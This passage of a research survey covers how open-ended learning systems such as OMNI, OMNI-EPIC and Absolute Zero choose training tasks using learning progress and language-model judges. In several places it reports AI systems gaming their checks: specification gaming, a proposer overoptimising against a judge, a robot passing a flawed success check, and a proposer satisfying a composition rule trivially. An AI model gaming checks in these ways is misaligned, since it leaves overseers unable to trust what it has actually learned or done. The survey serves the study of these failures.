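# Human and AI feedback for choosing tasks in open-ended learning systems

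## How an open-ended learning system picks its next task

An open-ended learning system is a machine-learning system that keeps producing new tasks, skills or artefacts without a fixed final goal. Most machine learning starts from a fixed task, such as winning at chess or labelling photographs, and trains a model to do it well. An open-ended system has, in principle, an endless supply of tasks but limited computing time, so it needs task selection, the repeated choice of which task to train on next. The system can make part of this choice from statistics on its own successes and failures. For the rest, researchers have turned to judgements by people and AI models.

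An open-ended learning system chooses and learns from tasks in a loop. A proposer writes or suggests candidate tasks, and a filter keeps those the system can learn at its present level. A judge, either a person or a model, then scores, ranks or rejects the remaining tasks. The learner attempts the tasks that pass and trains on the results, usually by reinforcement learning. In this method, successful attempts earn a numerical reward that makes the behaviour behind them more likely. The system stores the tasks and solutions in an archive, then compares later candidates with them and builds on them.

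Real systems merge some of these parts or leave them out. *SIMA 2* (2025) describes an agent for three-dimensional video games built on Gemini, Google's family of AI models. A Gemini model coupled to the running game sets tasks that the agent can probably achieve from its current position. A Gemini model then scores a video of each attempt from 0 to 100 against a written rubric, and the agent trains on its own scored experience. Human judgement enters through the rubric, which the researchers calibrated on a small set of recorded attempts until its scores agreed with people's choices between pairs of attempts. The rubric measures how well the agent did a task, but the judgement of whether the task was worth attempting rests mostly on the prompt that asks Gemini for achievable tasks. In one experiment, the agent trained repeatedly on a fixed set of tasks in ASKA, a game new to it, until its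 scores passed the success mark of 50 across the whole set. People supplied those tasks, so the experiment tested the training but not the system's choice of tasks.

### Novel and learnable to an observer

*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) defines a system as open-ended if the sequence of artefacts it produces is both novel and learnable to an observer. An artefact can be a design, a trained behaviour, a scientific paper or a task. Novelty means that, whatever the observer has learned so far, some later artefact will be harder to predict than the ones before it. Learnability means that the observer predicts any given artefact better after studying more of the history before it.

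Their everyday example is a research student who follows another laboratory's papers. The laboratory keeps publishing papers that surprise the student more than earlier ones did, but reading the earlier papers makes each new one easier to understand. A television showing random static doesn't meet the definition, because once viewers realize the picture is random, they have nothing left to learn. A television that switches to an unrelated pattern at each press of the remote control also fails, because although every channel is new, seeing one doesn't help the viewer predict the next.

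The definition leaves open which features of an artefact count. The student ignores a paper's typeface and studies its method, and for Hughes and colleagues interestingness lies in this choice of what to predict. A system that selects its own tasks needs a substitute for that choice inside the loop, which they call a proxy observer. A judge of tasks is one example. Real systems can also produce less novelty over time. AdA, an agent trained in a simulated world with 25 billion possible task variants, did so after about a month of training. Hughes and colleagues attribute this to the limited richness of the tasks and the limited size of the agent's network.

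### Learning progress

Before anyone asks whether a task is worthwhile, the system can set aside tasks on which practice would teach it nothing. Success rate alone is an unreliable way to identify them, as Kanitscheider, Huizinga and colleagues (2021) explain in *Multi-task curriculum learning in a complex, visual, hard-exploration domain*. A rule that skips tasks the learner always passes or always fails, and trains on the rest, can keep selecting a task the learner has already mastered. In the video game Minecraft, for example, a player can collect jungle planks only after starting in a jungle. If that happens in 20% of games, the learner's success rate can never rise above 20%, even once it has learned the task perfectly, so the rule would keep choosing the task indefinitely.

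They measure learning progress instead, meaning the recent change in the learner's success rate on a task. The system tests the learner at intervals and keeps a moving average of the results, here called the fast average. It then takes a moving average of the fast average, which gives a slower one. Learning progress is the absolute difference between the two. With a smoothing constant of 0.1, the value that Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023) used in *OMNI*, the updates are:

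fast average = 0.9 × old fast average + 0.1 × latest success rate

slow average = 0.9 × old slow average + 0.1 × fast average

The invented figures below show what this does to five kinds of task.

| Task | Measured success rates | Fast average | Slow average | Learning progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mastered | 0.95 throughout | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Impossible | 0 throughout | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Limited by luck | 0.20 throughout | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
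| Being learned | 0 for a long time, then 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| Being forgotten | 0.95 for a long time, then 0.45 three times | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.11 |

The measure now excludes the jungle planks task, along with the mastered and impossible tasks. It still includes the forgotten task because it counts declines in performance as well as improvements. When Kanitscheider and colleagues counted only improvements, training went round in circles. The learner got better at tasks on the surface of the Minecraft world, spent more time there, lost its skills underground, and later had to recover them.

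Both groups also magnify differences between low success rates, because they value a first success on a new task more than further improvement on an old one. Zhang and colleagues pass each average through the function f(p) = 0.9p / (p + 0.1(1 − 2p)) before subtracting. In the example, this raises the score of the task being learned from 0.10 to 0.37 and lowers that of the task being forgotten from 0.11 to about 0.02. The extra attention to new tasks therefore slows the response to the first signs of forgetting. Finally, the system turns the scores into sampling probabilities. Kanitscheider and colleagues give 90% of the sampling weight to roughly the top fifth of tasks, and the remaining 10% keeps the loss of old skills from going undetected.

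Their experiment asked a learner to obtain any of 107 Minecraft items on command. When the system drew tasks at random, the learner came to obtain 17 of them at least 5% of the time. Adding a bonus for picking up items that were new within the episode raised the count to 43, and restricting the bonus to items the learner could not yet obtain reliably raised it to about 70. The full method, which also chose tasks by learning progress, reached 82, so learning progress accounts for the smaller part of the gain. Each figure comes from a single run, because one run took 21 days on 32 GPUs. The researchers released the study as "partial work".

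Regular retesting is practical for 107 items but not for tens of thousands of tasks phrased in ordinary language. *MAGELLAN* (Gaven, Carta and colleagues, 2025) trains a language model to predict the learner's chance of success from the wording of a goal and the starting scene. It measures learning progress as the difference between the current predictor's estimate and that of an older copy. Practice on one goal updates the estimates for similar goals, including goals the learner has never tried. In a small text-based world with 25,000 goals, 80% of them impossible, MAGELLAN was the only method to reach 90% success in every category without help from experts. Another method, which was given ready-made groups of goals, learned faster because it could discard all the impossible ones together. The learner was a small model in a tightly controlled setting, and Gaven and colleagues advise against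 generalising the results to open-ended learning in the real world.

### Learnable and pointless

Suppose the learner can reliably collect six pieces of wood. Its success rate on "Collect 7 wood" starts somewhat lower and climbs with practice, so the task gets a good learning-progress score. The same happens with eight pieces, and then nine. The filter is working as designed, but the learner spends its training on collecting slightly more wood each time.

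Comparing new tasks with the archive does not rule out trivial variants, because "collect 7 wood" is absent from an archive that stops at six. A learner can often satisfy a stricter formula for novelty with solutions that look different but are still trivial. People can easily tell that a seventh piece of wood adds nothing, though few could write down the rule they are using. OMNI uses a language model to predict which tasks people would find interesting, in the hope that such models have learned this sense from human writing. Here, an interesting task is one that is both worthwhile and new compared with what the learner has already learned.

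### From comparisons to a score

Preference feedback, in which a person or an AI model picks one option over another, is one way to capture a judgement that nobody can define. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of one- to two-second video clips of an agent's behaviour and asked which was better. In some settings, people found it easier to compare clips than to give numerical scores. People can't judge every attempt a learner makes, so the researchers trained a second model, called a reward model, to predict people's answers and supply scores in their place.

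The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. Give each option a score r. The probability that a person prefers A to B is then

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) derives the right-hand form, which shows that only the difference between the scores matters. Christiano and colleagues compare this difference to the gap between two chess players' ratings, which predicts how often one beats the other.

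The same method works when the options are tasks. Suppose "build a shelter" scores 2.0 and "collect 7 wood" scores 0.5. The difference is 1.5, so the model predicts that people will choose the shelter about 82% of the time. Training penalises the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual answer, which is 0.20 if the person picks the shelter and 1.70 if they pick the wood. When someone picks the wood, training moves the two scores closer together, and if people keep picking it, the wood's score overtakes the shelter's. Over many pairs, training finds the scores that best explain people's choices. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which lowers the 82% to 79% and caps every prediction at 95%.

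Adding 100 to every score would leave all these probabilities unchanged, so the scale has no natural zero. This is harmless for many purposes. Sun and Shen (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argue that a reward model only needs to rank options correctly. The missing zero matters more in task selection, because comparisons can show that one task is better than another but not, by themselves, whether either is good enough to train on. A judge that has to reject tasks below some score therefore needs another way to set the cut-off.

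### Where feedback enters the loop

Feedback can adjust the weights that determine how likely the system is to pick each task already in its pool. One version of OMNI weights tasks by learning progress, then multiplies the weight of every task judged boring by 0.001. A wrong verdict wastes training time, but the task stays in the pool and a later verdict can restore its weight.

Feedback can also decide which new tasks enter the pool. This is necessary when there are infinitely many possible tasks, because no system could list and weight them all. For a simulated kitchen, Zhang and colleagues gave the language model GPT-4 lists of what the learner did well and what it could not yet do, and asked it for the next learnable and interesting tasks. GPT-4 both proposed and judged the tasks from one prompt, but a separate judge can instead accept or reject each proposal. Mistakes are harder to notice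 when selecting new tasks than when weighting existing ones, because the learner never attempts a rejected task and nothing later builds on it.

The last place feedback can enter is the proposer's own training. A proposer that is rewarded when the judge approves of its tasks will write more tasks like them. This steers the system more strongly than weighting or rejection does, but it also trains the proposer to find the judge's errors, since a mistakenly high score brings the same reward as a correctly high score. Zhang and colleagues warned that fine-tuning a task generator in this way might eventually make the judge a poor guide to what is interesting. This is an example of overoptimisation, which means optimising a proxy score so strongly that it stops tracking what it was meant to measure.

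### Worth, harmlessness and the safety of the trained learner

The criteria discussed so far address whether a task is worth learning, but not whether it is harmless. A learner may make strong progress on "Find a way into this server without the password", and a judge may consider the task new and valuable, but it may still be a task that nobody should give to the learner. Hughes and colleagues count such dual-use dangers among the risks of open-ended systems, and they distinguish steering a system towards safe artefacts from steering it towards interesting and useful ones. A reward model learns to predict how human raters would answer the question they were given, so if they chose the more interesting of two tasks, its scores don't reliably indicate harm.

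A learner can become unsafe even when every task it trains on is harmless. For example, if the task is "clear the table" and an automatic check confirms that the table is empty, a learner can pass by sweeping the plates onto the floor. Researchers call this specification gaming, and each pass rewards the habit. Hughes and colleagues also list goal misgeneralisation, in which the learner acquires a goal that fitted the training tasks and then pursues it where it no longer fits. A reviewer who read only the task descriptions would miss both problems.

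Training also changes abilities that the tasks do not cover. After its training on video games, the *SIMA 2* agent scored 15.4% lower than the original Gemini model on AIME, a mathematics competition for school students, and 19.5% lower on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. Its developers call the losses minor. These tests measure ability rather than safety, but nobody could have discovered the losses by reading task instructions such as gathering berries or putting out campfires. Checking whether a learner is still safe likewise requires testing the learner itself, before and after training, in situations that its tasks did not cover.

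## A language model as judge of which tasks are interesting

OMNI uses an off-the-shelf language model to judge which tasks are interesting, and instructs it only through the prompt. Later systems choose tasks the same way, on the premise that a model trained on human writing has learned what people find worth doing. Experiments with OMNI show that such a judge can speed up learning, but they are a much weaker test of the premise than they first appear.

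### How OMNI labels tasks

Zhang and colleagues applied the idea to two fixed lists of tasks before they let a model invent its own. One list came from Crafter, a two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft in which a player gathers materials and makes tools. The prompt for the language model GPT-3 describes a player who wants to learn as many different skills as possible. It then lists the tasks the player already does well and the tasks that need a label. GPT-3 labels each of these "True" for interesting or "False" for boring. Three worked examples come before the question. In one, the player can already collect wood, and "collect 2 wood" and "collect 3 wood" are labelled False, while "place furnace" is labelled True.

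The other list came from BabyAI, a grid world where the learner follows written instructions such as "go to a red ball". GPT-4 judged these tasks using a longer prompt, which describes an interesting task as roughly one that is novel, diverse, different enough from what the learner can already do, and worth learning. GPT-4 has to give its reasoning before its labels.

In each round of labelling, OMNI labels the unlabelled task with the highest success rate as interesting. It then presents all the interesting tasks so far to the language model as things the learner does well, and prompts it to identify which of the remaining tasks are boring. The rounds continue until every task has a label. Suppose "collect wood" has the highest success rate. OMNI automatically labels it interesting, because there is nothing yet to compare it with, and the model then marks "collect 2 wood" up to "collect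 10 wood" as boring. The next task labelled interesting might be "place table".

Labeling a task "boring" mostly means that an easier task already covers it. The Crafter prompt calls for different skills but doesn't mention whether they are worth having, so a useless task unlike any other on the list would probably pass.

The labels then change how often the learner practises each task. Suppose three tasks have sampling weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 based on learning progress, and the judge labels the first one boring. OMNI multiplies that task's weight by 0.001, reducing it to 0.0004. The weights now sum to 0.6004, so the boring task falls from 40% of samples to 0.0004 / 0.6004, or about 0.07%. Each of the other two rises from 30% to almost 50%.

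### Tests against learning progress alone

Zhang and colleagues compared OMNI with two simpler ways of choosing tasks. One draws tasks uniformly at random. The other uses learning progress alone, after adjusting each success rate for the rate a learner would achieve by acting at random, so that chance successes don't count as skill.

The Crafter experiments treated 15 of the game's own tasks as interesting and added 90 numerical repeats, such as "collect 7 wood", as boring distractors. They also included 1,023 "extremely challenging" tasks with the learner's success fixed at zero. The BabyAI experiments used 1,364 tasks, each a sequence of up to five instructions. In both settings, a task counted as learned once the learner succeeded at least 20% of the time.

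The third setting was AI2-THOR, a simulated kitchen with no fixed list of tasks. GPT-4 suggested three new tasks at a time, described each one in words and wrote code to check whether the learner had done it. For example, given a learner that could find an apple, a knife and a potato but could not pick up the apple, GPT-4 suggested slicing the potato, picking up the knife and finding the coffee machine. A task counted as learned at a 60% success rate.

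The table gives the median number of tasks learned over ten runs.

| How the system chose tasks | Crafter, interesting and boring tasks | Crafter, the 15 interesting tasks | BabyAI | AI2-THOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniformly at random | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Learning progress alone | 55 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| OMNI | 82 | 14 | 8 | 13 |

Random choice was bound to do badly in Crafter because about nine times in ten it picked a task that always failed, so the comparison with learning progress is more informative. Compared with learning progress, OMNI raised the average success rate on the 15 interesting tasks from 52% to 78%. Its learners also mastered more of the boring tasks, roughly 68 against 46, despite rarely practising them directly. This is probably because harder tasks involve practising easier ones. A player who wants an iron pickaxe has to collect wood several times along the way, so there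 is little need to practise "collect 4 wood" separately.

The BabyAI result is weaker than the doubling from four tasks to eight suggests. Averaged over all the tasks, the success rate was 0.75% with OMNI and 0.59% with learning progress alone. Most tasks were far too hard for any of the learners in the time available.

### What the comparisons leave open

The worked examples in the Crafter prompt label repeats of a known task as boring, and the test then measures whether GPT-3 can recognise such repeats. A model could do this by copying the pattern in the examples, without any wider sense of what interests people. The BabyAI examples also state the rule that recombinations of known instructions are boring.

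A further experiment supports this reading. Zhang and colleagues replaced GPT-3 with a sentence-embedding model, which turns each task description into a list of numbers so that similar wordings get similar numbers. A clustering program then grouped the descriptions, and any task in the same cluster as a known task counted as boring. On the task list with numerical repeats, this simple judge did as well as GPT-3, with no statistically significant difference.

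GPT-3 did significantly better than the embedding judge once the researchers added compound tasks such as "collect wood and make stone pickaxe". A compound task has a long and unusual description, so the embedding judge could wrongly rate it as new, even though a learner that can do both halves gains little from doing them in a row. The three examples in the Crafter prompt contain no compounds, so this result is better evidence than the main test that a language model adds something beyond matching words.

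Zhang and colleagues also compared OMNI with an oracle, a judge that applies labels they wrote by hand. In the main tests, learners did almost as well with the language model as with the oracle, and all but one of the differences had p-values above 0.05. In the Crafter test with compounds, the oracle was sometimes significantly better, but the gap was small (101 tasks against 96).

The near-tie shows that the model reproduced the researchers' own labels closely enough for training. It doesn't show that those labels match what people in general find interesting, because the same researchers chose the distractors, wrote the prompt and defined the oracle. In BabyAI, the oracle also mixed interest with difficulty. It counted only single-instruction tasks as interesting, partly because the learners never got far enough to benefit from longer ones.

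*SENSEI* (2025) uses a model that reads images and text to judge which situations a simulated robot should explore. It compares this model with a similarly built oracle, a set of hand-written rules that count a situation as interesting if, for instance, an object is moving, a drawer is open or the robot's hand is close to a handle. These rules essentially cover the tasks already in the robot benchmark. An oracle like this is a useful upper bound on performance in that benchmark, but it can't be used to test whether the model would recognise a worthwhile task that the benchmark's designers hadn't thought of.

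The kitchen experiment has a different weakness, which is that OMNI's lead of 13 tasks to 2 could come largely from GPT-4 suggesting learnable tasks, whether or not they were interesting. For the two baselines, a program generated random sequences of up to ten conditions and dropped those that were physically impossible, such as picking up the fridge. One remaining task combined breaking an egg, leaving a potato in the sink and slicing some bread. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that most of the random tasks were too difficult. GPT-4, by contrast, was told to suggest tasks that were both learnable and interesting. A baseline in which GPT-4 was told only to suggest learnable tasks would have separated the effect of learnability from that of interest.

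The scoring adds to the problem. Nobody can test a learner on infinitely many tasks, so the researchers tested it only on tasks that had already come up in training. A proposer can therefore score well by suggesting easy tasks.

### When a sensible label is wrong for the learner

Another test replaced some task descriptions with synonyms, such as "gather wood" for "collect wood". GPT-3 labelled the synonyms boring, as most people would, since both phrases describe the same action. But the learner received each task as a set of word codes and had no prior knowledge of language, so "gather wood" was a new task for it. It had to learn by practice that the two phrases meant the same thing.

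The label was therefore a mistake, and it removed most of OMNI's advantage. In total, the learner mastered 307 tasks with OMNI, 302 with learning progress alone, and 389 with the oracle, which counted the synonyms as interesting. The researchers then added a sentence or two to the prompt explaining that the learner treats synonyms as completely different tasks. GPT-3 changed its labels, and the total rose to 393. This repair required someone to notice and diagnose the problem. In small trials, GPT-3 and GPT-4 also revised their labels after seeing the learner's success rates, which suggests that the judge could make some of these corrections itself.

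*Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (2026) raises the same difficulty as a general objection. A judge that imitates people predicts what a person would want to learn next, but people and artificial learners have different architectures and start from different knowledge. A task that teaches a person a great deal may teach an artificial learner nothing, or the reverse. The paper adds that a system limited to human taste may overlook progress in areas where people have no intuitions yet. The synonym test is a small example of this mismatch. The researchers could fix it easily because they knew exactly what their learner lacked, but similar fixes will be harder when a learner's gaps are unknown.

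### Judging tasks written as code

Two other systems from 2023 take suggestions from a language model. Voyager, by Guanzhi Wang and colleagues, uses one to propose tasks in Minecraft, and its agent acts by running code that a model writes. ELLM, by Yuqing Du and colleagues, uses one to suggest goals that guide a learner's early exploration. Zhang and colleagues say that OMNI, unlike ELLM, takes the learner's past successes into account. They also say that OMNI's learner, unlike Voyager's agent, practises the basic actions directly, which may take more computing but doesn't confine the learner to what the code interface allows.

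All these systems work inside a world that someone else built. *OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) partly removed this limit by having language models write the worlds as well. Each task consists of a description in ordinary language and a Python program for a physics simulator. The program builds the scene, defines the reward and determines when an attempt ends. In the experiments, the learner was a simulated R2D2 robot that could move, turn and jump.

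The archive starts with three tasks. To propose a new one, the system picks a task from the archive at random and retrieves its nearest neighbours, up to five that the robot has learned and up to five that it has failed. It measures nearness by comparing embeddings of the tasks' descriptions and code. Given these examples, the language model Claude 3 Opus proposes a task that should be both learnable and interesting, then writes the code for it. If the code fails to run, the model receives the error message and tries again, up to five times.

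Claude 3 Opus receives only this small part of the archive, so it may propose a task that already exists elsewhere in it. A second model, GPT-4o, therefore judges each finished task against the ten most similar ones in the whole archive. Faldor and colleagues compare this to a researcher who gets an idea from a few papers and then searches the literature to check whether it is new. They also argue that evaluating a proposal is often easier for models than producing a good one. If GPT-4o rejects the task, the system discards it without training on it.

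A task that passes goes to the robot, which starts from the skills it learned on the most similar completed task. A success check, also written as code by a model, then tests whether the robot has completed the task. The system revises a failed task, for instance by simplifying the scene, and stores it as a failure if the robot still can't learn it.

The judge's standard is easy to meet. Its prompt lists several grounds for calling a task interesting, including novelty, surprise, usefulness to people and being fun to watch, and a task needs to meet only one of them. In the training run that Faldor and colleagues describe in most detail, the robot learned 16 tasks and failed 6, and the judge rejected 1. Claude 3 Opus did most of the selection in that run earlier, when it chose which tasks to propose.

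*Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* (2025) uses a similar check in a system where models acting as scientists invent families of tasks. GPT-4o compares each new family with the closest existing ones and decides whether it is "interestingly new". The researchers kept GPT-4o as the judge whichever model proposed the tasks, so that every proposer was held to the same standard. This makes the proposers easier to compare, but any systematic error in GPT-4o's judgments affects all of them.

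### Whether the robot did the task

In OMNI-EPIC, an automatic success check determines which tasks the archive records as learned, and later tasks build on that record. Fifty people watched videos of the robot, read the task descriptions and judged whether it had succeeded. Their answers matched the automatic check 72.7% of the time. This figure doesn't measure whether they found the tasks interesting.

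In one task from the published code, the robot must push a box against a wall, climb onto the box and jump from there to the top of the wall, but the success check tests only whether the robot is touching the wall. A robot that drove around the box and bumped into the wall would pass, and the reward program would also give it the bonus for jumping onto the wall. The archive could then list climbing among the robot's skills, and the proposer might generate harder climbing tasks even though the robot had never climbed anything.

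### Does the judge make the tasks more varied?

To measure variety, Faldor and colleagues ran the system for 200 rounds without training the robot, assuming it would succeed at every task. They placed the generated tasks on a two-dimensional map according to their embeddings, divided the map into a grid and counted how many cells contained at least one task. OMNI-EPIC filled more cells than either a version without the archive or a version that omitted both the request for interesting tasks and the second judge.

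Because the robot never attempted these tasks, the map measures the variety of the proposals. Some of the tasks may have been beyond the robot. In one, it has to pick up bricks, metal scraps and planks on a building site and sort them into bins, although according to the proposer's instructions the robot can push objects but can't pick them up. When the researchers repeated the measurement on shorter runs with real training, the trend was similar but the differences were not always statistically significant, which they attribute to the length of the runs.

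The statistics for the long runs also need care. Faldor and colleagues ran each method three times and report p-values below 0.05 from the Mann-Whitney U test, which ranks all the runs together and calculates how often chance would separate the two methods at least this clearly. The six ranks can be divided equally between two methods in 20 ways, and only two of these separate the methods completely, one with each method on top. The smallest exact two-sided p-value is therefore 2/20, or 0.1. A one-sided test can reach 0.05 but can't go below it.

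A common approximation based on the normal curve gives a p-value of 0.0495 for complete separation, or 0.08 with the usual correction for small samples. A value below 0.05 is therefore possible without the correction, but the approximation is unreliable with so few runs. OMNI-EPIC may well generate more varied tasks, and the result held for several grid sizes, but three runs per method are too few to establish the difference at the 5% level. The same limit applies to an extra Crafter test, in which Zhang and colleagues restored the game's monsters and hunger and reported a p-value below 0.05 from three runs per method.

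Neither comparison isolates the effect of the second judge. The version without interestingness omitted both the request for interesting tasks in the proposer's prompt and the later check, so either could account for the difference. The request is the more likely cause, because the check rejected only one task in the training run described in detail.

Faldor and colleagues also removed other parts of the system and counted how many tasks the robot learned, against 16 in the full run:

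| Change to OMNI-EPIC | Tasks learned |
|---|---|
| None | 16 |
| Failed tasks left out of the proposer's examples | 7 |
| Examples drawn at random from the archive | 5 |
| No mention of learnability in the proposer's prompt | 0 |

These appear to be single runs, so the exact numbers matter less than the size of the drop. Without the failed examples, the proposer kept suggesting tasks similar to ones the robot had already failed. The last result suggests that a language model asked only for interesting tasks will propose ones the learner can't do. However, the altered prompt also asked for rich environments with many different objects, which would have made the tasks harder anyway.

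In a separate test with five runs per method, the robot learned a median of 63.2% of tasks when it started from earlier skills and 36.8% when it started each task from scratch, although the confidence intervals overlap.

### A progress measure that relies on the same verdict

An open-ended system has no final score, so researchers need another way to tell whether it is still making progress. In 2020 Rui Wang and colleagues proposed ANNECS, the accumulated number of novel environments created and solved. It counts environments that were neither too easy nor too hard when the system created them and that the system eventually solved. A system could raise this count indefinitely with trivial variations, so Faldor and colleagues' version, ANNECS-OMNI, counts a task only if a language model also rates it as interesting compared with the tasks the system has already solved.

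On this measure OMNI-EPIC beat both reduced versions of itself over five runs, and its count kept rising until the runs ended. Five runs per method are enough for a p-value below 0.05. But OMNI-EPIC had already discarded any task that a language model judged uninteresting, and ANNECS-OMNI then used a language model to apply almost the same test to the remaining tasks. The version without interestingness had no such filter. A system can therefore score well because its filter and the measure rely on similar judgments, whether or not people would agree with them.

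The results fit this concern. For OMNI-EPIC, ANNECS and ANNECS-OMNI gave the same count, so the extra condition never excluded a task the robot had learned. Faldor and colleagues conclude that all the learned tasks were interesting. An equally good explanation is that the filter had already removed every task the examiner would have rejected.

OMNI-EPIC also led on plain ANNECS, which doesn't measure interest, so its advantage doesn't depend entirely on the overlap. But ANNECS still relies on the success checks that people disputed about a quarter of the time. The run described in detail covered only 23 tasks, so a rising count is weak evidence that the system would keep innovating over hundreds or thousands. Ratings from people who hadn't seen the model's verdicts would be a more independent test.

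### Do models and people find the same things interesting?

Since 2025, researchers have begun to compare models with people directly, mostly outside systems that train a learner. In *A Matter of Interest*, Mishra, Machino and colleagues (2025) recruited 63 people with university-level mathematics experience to rate 18 competition problems, including hand-written variants and two controls, from 0 to 100 for interest and difficulty. Twelve language models rated the same problems.

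The researchers compared average ratings using R², the share of the variation in one set of ratings that the other accounts for. Between models and people, R² ranged from about 0.48 to 0.78. Between two halves of the human raters, it was 0.72, so the best models predicted the average human rating about as well as another group of people would. The 0.72 figure is uncertain because there were so few problems, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.53 to 0.87.

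However, the models seemed to reach their ratings differently from people. Individual people's ratings of interest and difficulty were only moderately related, with an average R² of 0.47. For the reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, R² was 0.9 or higher, and tasks they rated as harder were also rated as more interesting. If the same holds for other kinds of tasks, these models' interest ratings would add little to a measure of difficulty. The models might also favour a hard but tedious task over an easy one that leads to something new.

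The models also failed to reproduce the disagreement among people. Mishra and colleagues measured how far, on average, one set of ratings would have to move along the 0 to 100 scale to match the distribution of another. Two halves of the human group differed by 9.5 points. The closest model, Mistral 7B Instruct, differed from people by 12.4 points, and GPT-5 by 21.2. The pooled ratings of four models differed from people's by about as much as the two human halves differed from each other, because the models' biases partly cancelled out. Adding more models tended to make the match worse, probably because models from the same family gave similar ratings.

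People with different tastes would keep different tasks for training. OMNI has one model give each task one of two labels, so a task that half of people would find fascinating can almost disappear from training. Mishra and colleagues recommend using several models in systems for mathematical discovery.

A language-model judge can also be tested against the choices people make in real work. *What makes a theorem interesting?* (2026) compares such a judge with the selections of mathematicians, and also tests a set of features that a computer can calculate. The judge and the features complement each other, so a system that relied on the judge alone would miss part of what guides mathematicians. Researchers can also inspect the weights on the features to see what drives a score, which is much harder to do with a language model's judgment.

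Rating a list of tasks is different from deciding what to pursue over time. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August et al., 2026) studied such decisions with a game about brewing potions. On each turn, the player picks one of six potions as a goal and then guesses its recipe of two or four ingredients. Some recipes help with others, but the player has to discover which. The study compared 175 people with five models, each run 50 times. Nobody paid the people to learn the recipes or told them a test would follow, so most of their effort came from their own interest.

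People gradually explored the potions and learned to make them, and their approaches varied. Most of the models either found one recipe that worked and kept using it, or performed surprisingly badly. Separate runs of the same model also behaved very similarly. Asking the models to reason step by step, or to answer as if they were the university students in the original experiment, helped only a little. The results held when acrobatic moves or invented words replaced the potions, and when a newer model, GPT-5.4, played the same on-screen version as the people.

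The comparison with OMNI is limited because a model in the game chooses goals for itself, whereas OMNI's judge labels tasks for a separate learner and has explicit instructions to favour different skills. OMNI's learning-progress measure would also stop the system from practising a mastered recipe indefinitely. Molinaro and colleagues say their findings still need confirmation in applied settings. But OMNI's premise is that language models have absorbed human judgement about what to learn next, and the models in this experiment chose differently from people who faced the same choices.

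## Rewarding the task writer with a judge's score

OMNI-EPIC discarded tasks that GPT-4o rejected, but it did not train Claude 3 Opus, the model that wrote them. Several newer systems train the task writer along with the learner, so over a long run the writer learns to produce whatever tasks earn a high reward, including those that score well only because of a flaw in the scoring.

Some researchers have tried to prevent this by making a judge's score part of the reward. In an experiment on mathematical theorems, a judge kept the proposer from filling the training with convoluted problems, but had much less effect on how many theorems the learner eventually proved.

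### A reward for difficulty

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained one language model as both proposer and learner, without any human-written problems. Each task consists of a short Python program, an input and the program's output. The learner sees part of this and must either predict the output, find an input that gives a known output, or write the program from some examples and a short description.

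The system runs each proposed program in Python to confirm that it finishes without errors and gives the same output twice. It also rejects programs that use certain packages, such as a package that can delete files. This second check screens for harmful tasks, but it protects only the machine that runs the code. It doesn't address how the model behaves after training, and Zhao and colleagues noticed some worrying reasoning in one of their trained models.

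The proposer's reward depends on how often the learner solves the task over several attempts:

reward = 1 − success rate, if the learner solves the task in some attempts but not all

reward = 0, if it solves the task in every attempt or in none

With eight attempts, a task solved once earns 0.875, a task solved four times earns 0.5, and a task solved seven times earns 0.125.

The formula seems to favour tasks on the very edge of impossible, but the success rate is only an estimate from a few attempts. If the learner's true chance of solving a task is p, and it makes eight independent attempts, the average reward is

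(1 − p) − (1 − p)^8

The second term is the probability that all eight attempts fail. The average reward for a task with a 1% chance of success is only 0.07, because the learner usually fails every time. The average peaks at 0.65 when the chance of success is about 26%, and is still 0.50 when the chance is 50%. The reward is therefore highest for tasks that are hard for the learner but clearly within its reach.

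The exact success rate at which the reward peaks may not matter much. Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, reran the method with a reward that peaked at a 50% success rate, and the final accuracy fell by 2%. They also found that, with the original reward, the proposer wrote harder questions as training went on, as intended.

Zhao and colleagues call this a learnability reward, but it measures the learner's current success rate, not its learning progress. A task limited by luck, like collecting jungle planks in Minecraft, could earn a reward of 0.8 indefinitely. The reward also doesn't depend on why a task is hard, so a problem that teaches a useful technique earns the same as one that is merely long and confusing if the learner solves them equally often.

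Prompting for harder tasks doesn't reliably help either. In a side experiment, Zhao and colleagues required the proposer to build new programs out of earlier ones, so that difficulty would accumulate. The proposer often wrote a new program that returned the earlier program's output, which met the requirement but added no difficulty. They also tried extra rewards for complicated code and for code unlike the examples in the prompt, but saw no significant improvement.

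### Adding a judge to the reward

Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* that difficulty rewards fail in long training runs. Their method, Self-Guided Self-Play, gives the proposer a specific goal and uses a judge to score how well each task serves it.

They tested it on theorem proving in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The goal was to prove as many of 3,323 fixed theorems as possible, from a collection ranging from school to undergraduate mathematics. Software had translated the theorems into Lean from ordinary mathematical writing, sometimes with errors that made them impossible to prove, so the researchers removed theorems that other models could disprove or judged unprovable. They also removed the easy ones. The proposer, learner and judge all started as copies of DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter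 model trained to write Lean proofs.

In each round, the learner makes eight attempts at every theorem. For each theorem the learner has never proved, the proposer reads the statement and writes a lemma, a simpler statement that should help prove the theorem. The learner then makes eight attempts at the lemma, and the Lean compiler checks the proofs. The learner trains on its correct proofs of any theorem or lemma that it solved in at most half of its attempts.

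The judge compares each lemma with the theorem it is supposed to help with, and gives three ratings:

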